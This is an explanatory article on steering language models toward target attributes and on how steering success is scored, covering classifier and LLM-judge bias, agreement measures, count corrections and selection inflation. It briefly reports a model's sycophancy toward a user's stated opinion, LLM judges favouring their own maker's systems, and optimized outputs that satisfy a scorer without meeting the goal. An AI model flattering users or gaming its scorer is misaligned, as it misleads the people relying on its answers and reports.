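# Reported Steering Success and Independent Judgment in Controlled Generation

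## Who reports steering success, and what the report is checked against

Controlled generation means making a generative model produce output with a property chosen in advance, called the target attribute, such as a positive tone, a given topic, a formal style or a length under 200 words. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into "hard" control over content, including structure and wording, and "soft" control over attributes such as sentiment, style and safety. For both, the basic measure of success is the control success rate, which is the share of outputs that have the target attribute. Human readers are slow and expensive, so a machine usually measures this rate.

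Automatic classification and human readers can disagree even about a very short text. In *Do NOT Classify and Count*, Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026) had three language models write brief stories with a given title and tone. In one story, which was meant to be positive and titled "Coffee with Sugar", a woman sweetens her coffee, finds the taste just right, and is ready for the day. A sentiment classifier, which sorts texts into positive, neutral and negative, might well label this positive because of words like "sweetness" and "perfectly", while a reader might call it a neutral account of breakfast. The score would then include a success that the reader would not count. In the study itself, the opposite error was far more common. Among the checked stories by Mistral-7B, OpenAI's GPT-5 rejected nine that the readers had accepted and accepted two that they had rejected.

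### Four ways to steer

Steering is any method that pushes a model's output toward a target attribute. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) sorts these methods by whether they act on the prompt, the model's weights, its internal activations, or the process that picks each next word.

Prompting changes only the model's input text. A developer adds an instruction, such as a request for an enthusiastic reply, and sometimes a few sample answers. Prompting is the simplest method and often the strongest. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts did better overall than the activation-altering methods it tested on three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also found prompting best on Google's small Gemma models, with fine-tuning second. Both papers used a language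 model, rather than human readers, to score the outputs.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training. The developer can train on texts that have the target attribute or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that a scoring model rates highly. The effect lasts, so the model needs no special instruction afterward.

Classifier-guided decoding works while the model writes. The classic version is the Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*. It starts from Bayes' rule:

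p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The probability of a text x given an attribute a is proportional to the language model's probability for x times a classifier's probability that x has the attribute. Before each new word, PPLM makes small changes to the model's activations that raise the classifier's score, usually three to ten times, and then draws the word from the altered model. It can also generate several texts and keep the one with the highest score. A classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute was enough to steer a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. Without a constraint, the procedure soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier still scores highly, so PPLM also pulls the output back toward what the unmodified model would probably write.

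A steering vector changes activations too, but researchers compute it once, before generation starts. In the simplest method, they run the model on texts with and without the attribute, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract the "without" average from the "with" average to get a direction w. During generation, they replace each activation h at that layer with h + αw, where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes away from the attribute. Miehling and colleagues give an example with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes. The model sided with a user who had stated a firm opinion, but gave a more balanced answer when they subtracted the vector.

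### Scorers and ground truths

A guiding classifier is one that the steering method uses to push or select outputs, like the sentiment classifier inside PPLM. Its score takes little extra computation because the classifier is already running, but the method has already optimized the text against it. An external classifier only scores finished outputs. Dathathri and colleagues trained a separate sentiment model to do this and also used human raters. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to rate whether, or how strongly, an output has the target attribute. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to grade each output from 0 to 4. Self-assessment is the generating or steered model's own statement, for instance that its story is positive, that it dislikes risk, or that someone has altered its activations.

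These names describe roles in an experiment, and the roles can overlap. Wu and colleagues split their test instructions in half. They used an LLM judge's ratings on one half to choose the steering strength, then reported the same judge's ratings on the other half. The judge therefore influenced how strongly the text in the second half was steered, although it wrote none of that text.

Testing any of these reports requires a ground truth, meaning an independent check on the same outputs or the same model. The check can use human ratings, a program or behavior in a task, depending on the target attribute. Human ratings are the right check for perceived tone, because it depends on how a text strikes readers. But a few lines of code can check word counts and similar requirements more reliably than a person can. For example, one test prompt that Miehling and colleagues reproduce asks for an email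 of at least 500 words, with two given keywords and no commas, all of which code can check.

Testing a disposition such as caution about risk requires observing what the model chooses, for example when it is offered a sure payment or a gamble. Cautious-sounding prose is evidence only about tone, because a model could write it and still choose the gamble.

In a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, the kind of check a target needs can change as the target becomes more specific. The broadest version of one target asks the model to express autonomy, the next asks it to do so through self-directed choices, and the narrowest requires the word "self-authored". A text search can establish that the word is present but not that the reply expresses autonomy, since a reply can contain the word and still defer to other people throughout. The benchmark uses an LLM judge at every level, including the narrowest,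 where a text search would have been enough.

### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the scorer and the ground truth give the same label. It is easy to interpret but can overstate how well the scorer detects failures. If people accept 90 of 100 steered outputs and an LLM judge accepts all 100, agreement is 90% even though the judge missed all 10 failures.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the formula:

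κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall acceptance rate but assigned labels independently of the other. In the example, the raters would both accept by chance 0.9 × 1.0 = 90% of the time and both reject by chance 0.1 × 0 = 0% of the time. So p_e is 0.9, the same as p_o, and kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

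Another approach is to look at successes and failures separately. The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the scorer accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of real failures that it accepts. A judge that accepts everything scores 100% on both. In the study by Saaro and colleagues, readers accepted 87 of the 100 checked stories by Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested. GPT-5 accepted 75 of those 87 and none of the other 13, for a true positive rate of 86% and a false positive rate of zero. It agreed with the readers on 88% of the stories, barely more than the 87% for a judge that accepts everything, but its kappa is 0.62, while that judge's is zero. The two rates also determine how far the share of accepted outputs is from the true success rate.

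Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how common each label is. If a scorer judging 100 outputs accepts two that people reject and rejects two that people accept, kappa is 0.92 when people accept 50 of the outputs but 0.48 when they accept 96. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for test sets where one label dominates, citing a paradox that Cicchetti and Feinstein described in 1990. But the drop partly reflects a real problem with the scorer, which in the second case accepted two of the only four outputs that people rejected.

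*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to kappa on principle, arguing that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the true labels are known. Its preferred measure averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures. By this measure, the judge that accepts everything scores 50%, and GPT-5 scores 93% on the Llama stories. The argument is strong when a program supplies the true labels, but weaker for tone, where the labels come from another set of fallible raters.

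The choice of measure can change how well LLM judges appear to perform. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired answers with human preferences, and found raw agreement of about 85% but a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since with three equally common labels the correction would lower 85% only to about 0.78. The raw figure also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them.

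When scores are on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation. *CTRLEval* (Ke, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) collected five human ratings from 1 to 5 for each steered text and correlated the averages with the scores of automatic metrics. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together and ignores their level, so a judge that scores every text one point lower than the readers do still correlates perfectly with them. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) tested three models that grade answers about images, and all three compressed the scale, scoring poor answers too high and excellent ones too low.

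### Single outputs, averages and rankings

All these measures compare verdicts on single outputs. Someone choosing a steering method may care more about its average success rate, or only about which method is best, and agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on another. A judge that wrongly accepts ten outputs and wrongly rejects ten others reports exactly the right average. The reverse can happen with rankings, as in these invented figures:

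| Steering method | Readers accept | Judge accepts | Error in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 68% | −22 points |
| B | 80% | 61% | −19 points |
| C | 70% | 52% | −18 points |

A judge model can get every average score wrong by a wide margin and still rank the systems correctly. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compares such a judge to a strict teacher. In that study, 13 judge models marked nine other models' answers to trivia questions. Mistral-7B agreed only moderately with people on single answers (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.66), yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.98). Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave a model a total score more than 10 points off.

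The stories from Saaro and colleagues show both outcomes. Readers accepted 87, 80 and 76 of the 100 stories they checked from each of three generators. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model prompted to label sentiment, gave acceptance rates of 72.0%, 71.7% and 70.5% on 10,000 stories from each. The order is the same, but all three rates are lower than the readers', and the gap between first and third shrinks from 11 points to 1.5. An off-the-shelf sentiment classifier gave 60.9%, 63.5% and 59.9%, which ranks the readers' second-best generator first. The readers' order is also uncertain, since with 100 stories per generator, Saaro and colleagues estimate a 0.85 probability that the top generator beats the second.

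A scorer that makes much the same error on every system can still rank them correctly, but it is hard to know in advance whether its errors are that even. Han and Kim (2026) tested this in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, using 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They expected five recent LLM judges to agree poorly with single votes but still rank the nine systems well. Agreement was poor, with a median kappa of 0.22, but the quality of the rankings varied widely. Two judges put only 2 of the 36 possible pairs of systems in a different order from the human votes, while the worst judge reversed 15, close to what random ordering would give. Three of the five also favored systems from their own maker more than the voters did, which is the kind of uneven error that makes a ranking wrong.

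### When readers disagree with one another

Human ratings are a noisy ground truth, and the amount of noise depends on the attribute. People marking trivia answers for Thakur and colleagues matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Emotion is harder to rate. In *EmoTrace-Bench* (2026), a test of emotional expression in generated video, pairs of raters agreed 85.7% of the time on whether a clip showed the intended emotion and 77.9% on its intensity, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.65 and 0.50. The ratings that Ke and colleagues collected confirm the same problem in steered text. Published labels can hide such disagreement. Saaro and colleagues had two researchers label the stories independently and then settle their differences by discussion, so the final labels don't show where the two had disagreed.

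Disagreement among readers limits how closely any scorer can agree with them. Suppose two readers give the same yes-or-no label to 80% of outputs. On the other 20%, a scorer's label can match only one reader's, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90%. A scorer that averages 85% agreement is therefore close to the maximum.

A judge can agree with human readers more than they agree with each other, so matching or beating the human figure does not show that it labels text as well as a person. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a judge labeled whether a model held its position when challenged or gave way. Two people reached a kappa of 0.395 with each other, and the judge reached 0.405 to 0.469 with them. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous cases, which is plausible, but the comparison covers only 30 items.

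Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond correlation* that comparing a model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another can hide the model's errors. They used sentence pairs that five people had each labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Over the whole set, a language model's agreement with the human majority (0.72 after correction for chance) was slightly higher than the people's agreement with one another (0.70). On the 58% of pairs that all five people labeled the same way, human agreement is 1.00 by construction, but the model reached 0.83, so it made errors that ambiguity in the pairs doesn't explain.

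## Why counting classifier verdicts misstates the success rate

Researchers usually report a control success rate by running a classifier over every output and publishing the share it accepts. This method, called classify and count, can give the wrong rate even with a good classifier. The classifier rejects some real successes, which lowers the count, and accepts some real failures, which raises it, so the count is right only if the two errors cancel.

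Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, worked out how far off the count will be, and Saaro and colleagues credit Forman for the relation they use. Call the true success rate p, and write tpr and fpr for the classifier's true and false positive rates. Successes make up p of all outputs and failures make up 1 − p, so:

reported rate = tpr × p + fpr × (1 − p)

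A classifier with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 can overstate or understate a steering method's success rate, depending on how often the method really succeeds. If it succeeds on 300 of 1,000 outputs, the classifier accepts 270 of the successes and 70 of the 700 failures, so the reported rate is 34%, four percentage points too high. If it succeeds on 900, the classifier accepts 810 of the successes and 10 of the 100 failures, so the reported rate is 82%, eight points too low.

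The classifier overcounts successes when the true success rate p is below fpr / (fpr + 1 − tpr), which is 50% here, and undercounts them when p is above it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with an fpr of 0.3 and a tpr of 0.9, for which the threshold is 75%. The reported difference between two methods is the true difference multiplied by tpr − fpr, so the two methods above, which are 60 points apart, have reported rates only 48 points apart.

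Forman rejects moving the classifier's acceptance threshold until its two errors cancel, because the right threshold depends on p, which the count is supposed to measure. In a test on 21 text-sorting tasks where 20% of the items were positive, enlarging the training set did not make the classify and count estimate converge on 20% either.

Scoring more outputs doesn't help, because it removes only the random part of the error. With 100 outputs and a reported rate of 34%, the 95% interval runs from about 25% to 43%, which includes the true rate of 30%. With 10,000 outputs, the interval narrows to about 33% to 35% and excludes the true rate. Lee and colleagues simulated this with test sets of 1,000 answers and found that the supposed 95% intervals around the raw count almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of p.

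### Recovering the true rate

Anyone who knows the two error rates can solve the relation for p:

p = (reported rate − fpr) / (tpr − fpr)

In the first example, the formula gives (0.34 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.3, which is the true success rate. Lee and colleagues trace it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The denominator measures how well the classifier tells successes from failures. If the classifier accepts both at the same rate, the denominator is zero and the verdicts carry no information about p. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* makes the stronger assumption that tpr is above fpr, but Forman points out that the formula also holds for a classifier that is worse than chance, since its verdicts can be reversed. The formula can also give an impossible success rate. If the classifier above accepted only 5%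 of outputs, the result would be −6%, which Forman's method would replace with zero.

In practice nobody knows the error rates in advance, so people have to label some outputs to estimate them, and those estimates have errors of their own. If r is the reported rate over N outputs, and people have labeled m₁ successes and m₀ failures, the standard error of the corrected rate is roughly:

√[ r(1 − r)/N + p² · tpr(1 − tpr)/m₁ + (1 − p)² · fpr(1 − fpr)/m₀ ] / (tpr − fpr)

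Collecting more classifier verdicts shrinks only the first term, and the other two shrink only when people label more outputs. A weak classifier makes all three terms larger because its tpr − fpr is small.

### Three generators, 30,000 stories

Saaro and colleagues tested how much this matters for steered text. They took 10,000 pairs of a title and a target sentiment (3,500 positive, 3,500 negative and 3,000 neutral) and used a short prompt to ask three language models for a story of under five sentences for each pair. Neutral stories were the hardest to get. For example, when asked for a neutral story titled "Money", a model wrote about a woman whose jackpot ends her financial worries.

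The two human annotators, both researchers in computational linguistics, labeled the stories for the same 100 pairs from each model. Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-5 and the small off-the-shelf sentiment model then labeled everything. The results include a fourth classifier, abbreviated FIB, which the paper never describes.

| Generator | People (100 stories) | FIB | Small sentiment model | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5 |
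|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87% | 48.4% | 60.9% | 72.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 80% | 42.2% | 63.5% | 71.7% | 74.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 36.2% | 59.9% | 70.5% | 74.6% |

All twelve classifier rates are below the human ones. The relation predicts this when most outputs succeed, because the classifier then has many successes to wrongly reject and few failures to wrongly accept. This also fits the considerable gap between human and classifier scores that Dathathri and colleagues reported for PPLM.

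The human rates are uncertain. With 87 successes in 100 stories, the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 92%. GPT-5's rate of 79.7% is just inside that interval, and the other three classifiers' rates are well outside it. The totals alone therefore don't prove that GPT-5 undercounts successes. The 100 stories that people also labeled are better evidence, because all 12 of GPT-5's errors on them were wrong rejections.

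Applying the inverted formula to the Llama-3.3-70B stories narrows the gap between three classifiers' success rates from 19 points to 5. The small sentiment model accepted 60 of the 87 successes, so its tpr is 69%, and it accepted none of the 13 failures. Dividing its raw rate of 60.9% by 0.69 gives a corrected rate of 88%. The same steps give 87% for Llama-3.2-3B and 92% for GPT-5. The paper gives only totals for the undescribed classifier, so its rate can't be corrected this way.

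Classify and count also makes a doubtful ranking look certain. The small sentiment model's counts put Llama-2-7B 2.6 points ahead of Llama-3.3-70B, although the larger model has a 0.85 probability of being better based on the human labels. Saaro and colleagues calculate that same probability as 0.00 from the counts, because with 10,000 stories per model, a 2.6-point gap is very unlikely to arise by chance.

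The inverted formula still ranks the two generators in the opposite order from the human labels, giving 88% for Llama-3.3-70B and 92% for Llama-2-7B. But each figure has a standard error of 6 or 7 points, so the estimates from this classifier don't show which generator has the higher success rate.

The human labels have problems too. The published comparisons between classifiers and people cover only 98 stories for Llama-2-7B and 96 for Mistral-7B, and the paper doesn't account for the rest. The probability of 0.85 matches 80 successes out of 98 stories, whereas 80 out of 100 would give about 0.90. If the missing stories had no usable label, the human rates for these two generators are 82% and 79%, and Llama-3.3-70B leads Mistral-7B by 8 points instead of 11.

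The two annotators agreed on 257 of the 300 stories before discussion, a kappa of 0.76. They worked from written guidelines that settle some debatable cases by rule. In one example from the guidelines, a woman crashes her car into a lamppost and comes away shaken but unhurt, and the story counts as neutral. Other readers might well call it negative, and a classifier that did the same would be wrong only under these guidelines. Saaro and colleagues describe their datasets as toy datasets built to illustrate the method, so the exact size of the undercount probably doesn't carry over to longer texts or other attributes.

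### Counting animals in images

The second experiment used a target that is easier to check. The prompts asked three image generators for one to six animals of a given type, such as two sheep or three dogs, and an image succeeded if it showed the right number. The two annotators agreed on 277 of 300 images, a kappa of 0.94. Three models counted the animals automatically: YOLOv8 and DETR, which draw boxes around objects, and LLaVA, which answers questions about images.

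| Generator | People (100 images) | LLaVA | YOLOv8 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 61% | 56.7% | 60.8% | 62.7% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 65% | 60.7% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| Stable Cascade | 5% | 0% | 10.1% | 9.2% |

For the two better generators, the bias was often small, and DETR came within two points of the human rate on both. With true rates near 60%, false acceptances and false rejections can roughly cancel. YOLOv8's total for Stable Diffusion was nearly perfect, even though it wrongly accepted ten of the 100 labeled images and wrongly rejected five. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labeling rules, which don't count an animal that is mostly outside the frame.

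Stable Cascade rarely drew the right number of animals, and its totals were much worse in relative terms. Counting YOLOv8 or DETR verdicts gave about twice the human rate, as expected when nearly every output is a failure. But people found only 5 successes in the 100 labeled images, which gives an interval of about 2% to 11%, so even the doubled rates could be right. LLaVA rejected all 10,000 images. It therefore matched the human labels on 95 of the 100 labeled images, but the inverted formula can't correct its total because its tpr and fpr are both zero.

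The paper reports that, for images, all three detectors' counts make it certain that Stable Diffusion ranks above FLUX, while the human labels give a probability of 0.28. Only YOLOv8's counts support that certainty, because LLaVA and DETR both counted more successes for FLUX.

### Why each generator needs its own error rates

Measuring a classifier's error rates once and reusing them for every generator would save a lot of labeling. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid only if the classifier's errors depend on whether an output is a success and on nothing else about it. They consider this condition plausible when the judge and its prompt stay the same. But generators can fail in different ways, some harder to spot than others. For example, a slightly cheerful story is easier to mistake for a neutral one than a story about a lottery win is.

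The image data show that error rates measured on one generator can badly misstate another's success rate. YOLOv8 wrongly accepted 10 of 39 failed images from Stable Diffusion but only 1 of 95 from Stable Cascade. Correcting the Stable Cascade total with the error rates from Stable Diffusion gives an estimated success rate of −24%. Correcting it with Stable Cascade's own error rates gives 11%, although that tpr is based on only five successful images. The stories are weaker evidence against reusing error rates, because GPT-5's tpr was between 86% and 88% on all three generators, and differences that small could be chance.

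Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where correcting with reused error rates made a comparison worse than leaving it uncorrected. Two language models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with an answer key, and LLM judges marked the answers. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' totals with the same set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49).

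The judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (tpr − fpr) was about 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference between the models then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Fiedler therefore recommends publishing tpr − fpr for each model, with intervals, before trusting any corrected comparison. The experiment tested correct answers rather than steering, but the algebra is the same, and steering evaluations run the same risk when they keep a fixed scorer while generators change.

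Some researchers do state the assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Measured against human labels for 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 had a true positive rate of 87% and a false positive rate of 3%. The paper's correction was based on the assumption that these rates held for all 65,704 pairs.

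### Bayesian classify and count

Saaro and colleagues recommend a correction that estimates the success rate and both error rates together, separately for each generator. *Improving Quantification with Minimal In-Domain Annotations* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as Bayesian classify and count. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) had already put the same relation into a Bayesian model. GPT-5's verdicts on the Llama-3.3-70B stories show how the correction works.

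1. People and the classifier both label 100 stories. People accept 87 and reject 13. GPT-5 accepts 75 of the 87 and none of the 13.
2. These counts give a starting distribution for each unknown. The method uses Beta distributions, which cover values from 0 to 1 and get narrower as the counts grow. The success rate p gets Beta(88, 14), the tpr gets Beta(76, 13) and the fpr gets Beta(1, 14). Although GPT-5 made no false acceptances, 13 failures are too few to establish that its fpr is zero, and values up to about 19% remain plausible.
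3. The classifier labels the other 9,900 stories. For any combination of p, tpr and fpr, the relation predicts what share it should accept, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of the number it actually accepted.
4. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting distributions by that probability. A sampling algorithm then draws many combinations in proportion to the result, and the values of p among them form the final estimate.

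GPT-5 accepted about 79.7% of the stories. A success rate of 0.87 with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05 predicts about 70%, so the verdicts nearly rule out that combination. But a success rate of 0.90 with a true positive rate of 0.88 and a false positive rate of 0.05 predicts 79.7%, and so do rates of 0.93, 0.855 and 0.03, in the same order. Because these two combinations predict the same acceptance rate, collecting more verdicts can't distinguish them, and only the human labels make one more plausible than the other.

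The correction made the comparisons between generators much less extreme. The human labels alone give a probability of 0.85 that Llama-3.3-70B beats Llama-2-7B, and 0.66 that Llama-2-7B beats Mistral-7B.

| Classifier | Llama-3.3-70B beats Llama-2-7B: raw counts | Corrected | Llama-2-7B beats Mistral-7B: raw counts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small sentiment model | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
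| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.68 |

All the corrected probabilities favor the same generator as the human labels. This agreement supports the method less than it seems to, because the method also uses those labels as its starting point for p, which keeps the corrected estimates fairly close to them. A stricter test would compare the estimates with human labels that the method had not used. In another field, von Däniken and colleagues applied the method to datasets of hateful and offensive language with 100 labels each and found that it did markedly better than classify and count.

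### What a classifier verdict is worth

Saaro and colleagues also measured how much the classifier's verdicts add to the human labels. They fitted a Beta distribution to the final estimate of p, calculated how many human labels would give the same certainty, and subtracted the 100 labels they actually had. For GPT-5 on the Llama-3.3-70B stories, 9,900 verdicts were equivalent to about 104 human labels, or roughly 96 verdicts per label. This was the best result for text. The small sentiment model's verdicts on the same stories were equivalent to 28 labels.

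The figure is so low because, with this many verdicts, nearly all the remaining error in the standard error formula comes from GPT-5's tpr, which is estimated from 87 labeled successes. The inverted formula has a standard error of about 4.0 points, compared with about 3.4 for counting the 100 human labels. The 9,900 verdicts, corrected this way, therefore give a slightly less precise estimate than the labels used to correct them. Bayesian classify and count has about twice the information of the labels alone because it combines the verdicts and the labels.

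For images the value ranged more widely. DETR's verdicts on FLUX were worth about 270 labels, while LLaVA's on Stable Cascade were worth −33, which means they left the estimate less certain than the human labels alone had. Verdicts also become more valuable when people label more outputs, because more labels give a better estimate of the error rates. In a simulation with 500 human labels instead of 100, GPT-5's verdicts were worth about 480 more.

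Other corrections use the labels more efficiently than the inverted formula does. Prediction-powered inference takes the average difference between human and classifier labels on the labeled outputs and adds it to the classifier's overall rate. For GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, people accepted 12 points more than the classifier did, so the estimate is 79.7% plus 12 points, or about 92%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with large samples, this estimate has a lower variance than the one from the inverted formula. However, Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if successes are more or less common among the labeled outputs than among the rest, for example because someone deliberately labeled extra failures.

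Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction of its verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A judge much stronger than the generator can save more, but in their experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench this was rare and happened only when leading models judged substantially weaker ones.

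## When the steering method is scored by its own classifier

Researchers can correct a classifier's success count for its errors only if the classifier accepts real successes and real failures at different rates. This may not hold for outputs that the classifier helped to choose. Suppose a model succeeds on 300 of 1,000 outputs, and a classifier accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. A steering method uses the classifier as a filter, and the model replaces each rejected output until one passes. Of every 340 outputs that pass, 270 are real successes and 70 are failures, so filtering raises the true success rate from 30% to 79%. But if researchers score the finished outputs with the same classifier, it accepts all of them, and the measured success rate is 100%. Its true and false positive rates on these outputs are also both 100%, so the correction, which divides by the difference between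 the two rates, would divide by zero. Measuring the real improvement would require a second scorer or human readers.

### How selection inflates a score

Many methods choose outputs by a numerical score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose an output's score is its merit plus an error, and that both vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The method generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The expected maximum of n standard normal draws is 1.03 for n = 4 and 1.77 for n = 16, according to Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The scores here have a standard deviation of √2, which gives these averages:

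| Outputs generated | Score of the one kept | Its merit | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Half of the kept output's score is merit because merit accounts for half of the variance in scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that when merit and error are normally distributed, merit's share of the score is Var(merit) / (Var(merit) + Var(error)). If the error's standard deviation were halved, the best of 16 outputs would score 1.98 and have a merit of 1.58.

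A second scorer with unrelated errors would, on average, give the highest-scoring of 16 outputs its true merit of 1.25. But classifiers trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second would score that output at about 1.88 on average, which still includes half of the overstatement.

Choosing settings by their scores also inflates those scores. In Hu and Tang's experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points above. The questions had known answers, so the inflation came from small samples rather than a faulty scorer.

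Fresh test items remove that kind of inflation, but not errors that a scorer makes consistently on some kinds of text. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate on average and researchers test it on separate data. Choosing the option with the best prediction still leads to a real outcome of zero, because the model is wrong about the chosen option.

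*Embedded Agency* (2019) uses two terms from the literature on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize for it. Regressional Goodhart is the ordinary effect of noise, as in the table. Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches unusual cases where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. It is harder to anticipate because the correlation may have held in every case anyone had checked.

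### A code that satisfies only the classifier

Bing and Shao (2026), in *The Illusion of Control*, found a severe failure of this second kind. They steered language models through a concept bottleneck, a short list of numbers (the "code") that carries the target attributes. During training, an encoder turns a real review into a code, and small classifiers called heads learn to predict each attribute from it. An injector uses the code to adjust the language model's activations while the model learns to reproduce the review. When the model writes new text, there is no review to encode, so the code must come from another source.

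Classifier inversion uses an optimizer to adjust the numbers in the code over 50 steps so that the heads predict the target attributes from them. The optimizer succeeded. Bing and Shao then used separate classifiers from an existing benchmark of restaurant reviews to score the generated text on sentiment, cuisine, tense and a label for the writer's gender. Guessing would score 42.5% on average, since cuisine has five values and the others have two each.

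Bing and Shao compared inversion with a much simpler method on the same trained models. They trained a small network, called the prior, to predict the average code of the training reviews that had a given combination of attributes.

| Language model | Inversion, combinations seen in training | Prior, a combination not seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M parameters | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355M | 46.9% | 61.5% |
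| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B | 45.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 41.5% | 76.1% |

The prior did better even though it had the harder task, scoring 67.7% with the smaller GPT-2 and 81.7% with Llama on the combinations seen in training. Inversion still scored lower when given more optimization. Bing and Shao tried nine settings of step size and number of steps on the smaller GPT-2 and three of them on Llama, and the best result was 47%.

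The inverted codes were unlike any the injector was trained on. Scaled so that a real review's code is about 1 from the center of the training codes, the prior's codes were at 0.5 to 0.6 and the inverted ones at 3.3 to 3.7, about 3 to 7 times as far out as codes that worked. In Llama, the injector's adjustment grew from 3.3 times the size of the activations at the first layer to 85 times at the last. The smaller GPT-2 overshot much less. When the target was a negative review of a bar, it produced a loop of words such as "class", "kids" and "special".

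Adding a penalty for distance from the training codes partly repaired inversion, which supports this explanation. Accuracy rose to 57.4% on the smaller GPT-2 and 52.8% on Llama, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, fell from about 130 to about 20 on GPT-2. A gentler penalty that applied only outside the normal range of codes also helped. The best penalized versions still trailed the prior by 7 points on GPT-2 and 29 on Llama, because staying near the training data makes the text readable, but accurate steering also requires a code near the right part of that data.

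The result applies to models with this kind of bottleneck. Most other guided methods include a term to keep the text fluent, but such a term is no guarantee. PPLM has one and scores 42.5% on the same benchmark, in published figures that Bing and Shao quote.

### External classifiers on broken text

Separate classifiers can also mislead when the text is badly degraded. In one of Bing and Shao's tests, the only unseen combination was a negative, present-tense review of an American restaurant, labeled male. On Llama's inverted output, the benchmark's classifiers tended to predict "negative", "male" and "present" whatever the text contained. Those predictions matched three of the four target attributes, so text that was mostly gibberish scored 64% on average over five training runs. The same models scored 41% on the other 39 combinations.

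Bing and Shao therefore also held out half of the 40 combinations, and on that half the prior led inversion by 7 to 19 points. The artefact probably still affects this comparison somewhat, although they describe it as free of the artefact. For the three models with scores on both halves, inversion scored 48% to 53% on the unseen half and 35% to 40% on the seen half. Each model's two scores average 43% to 44%, close to guessing. Fixed default labels would produce this pattern if they happened to match more targets in the unseen half. The prior's real lead would then be larger than reported.

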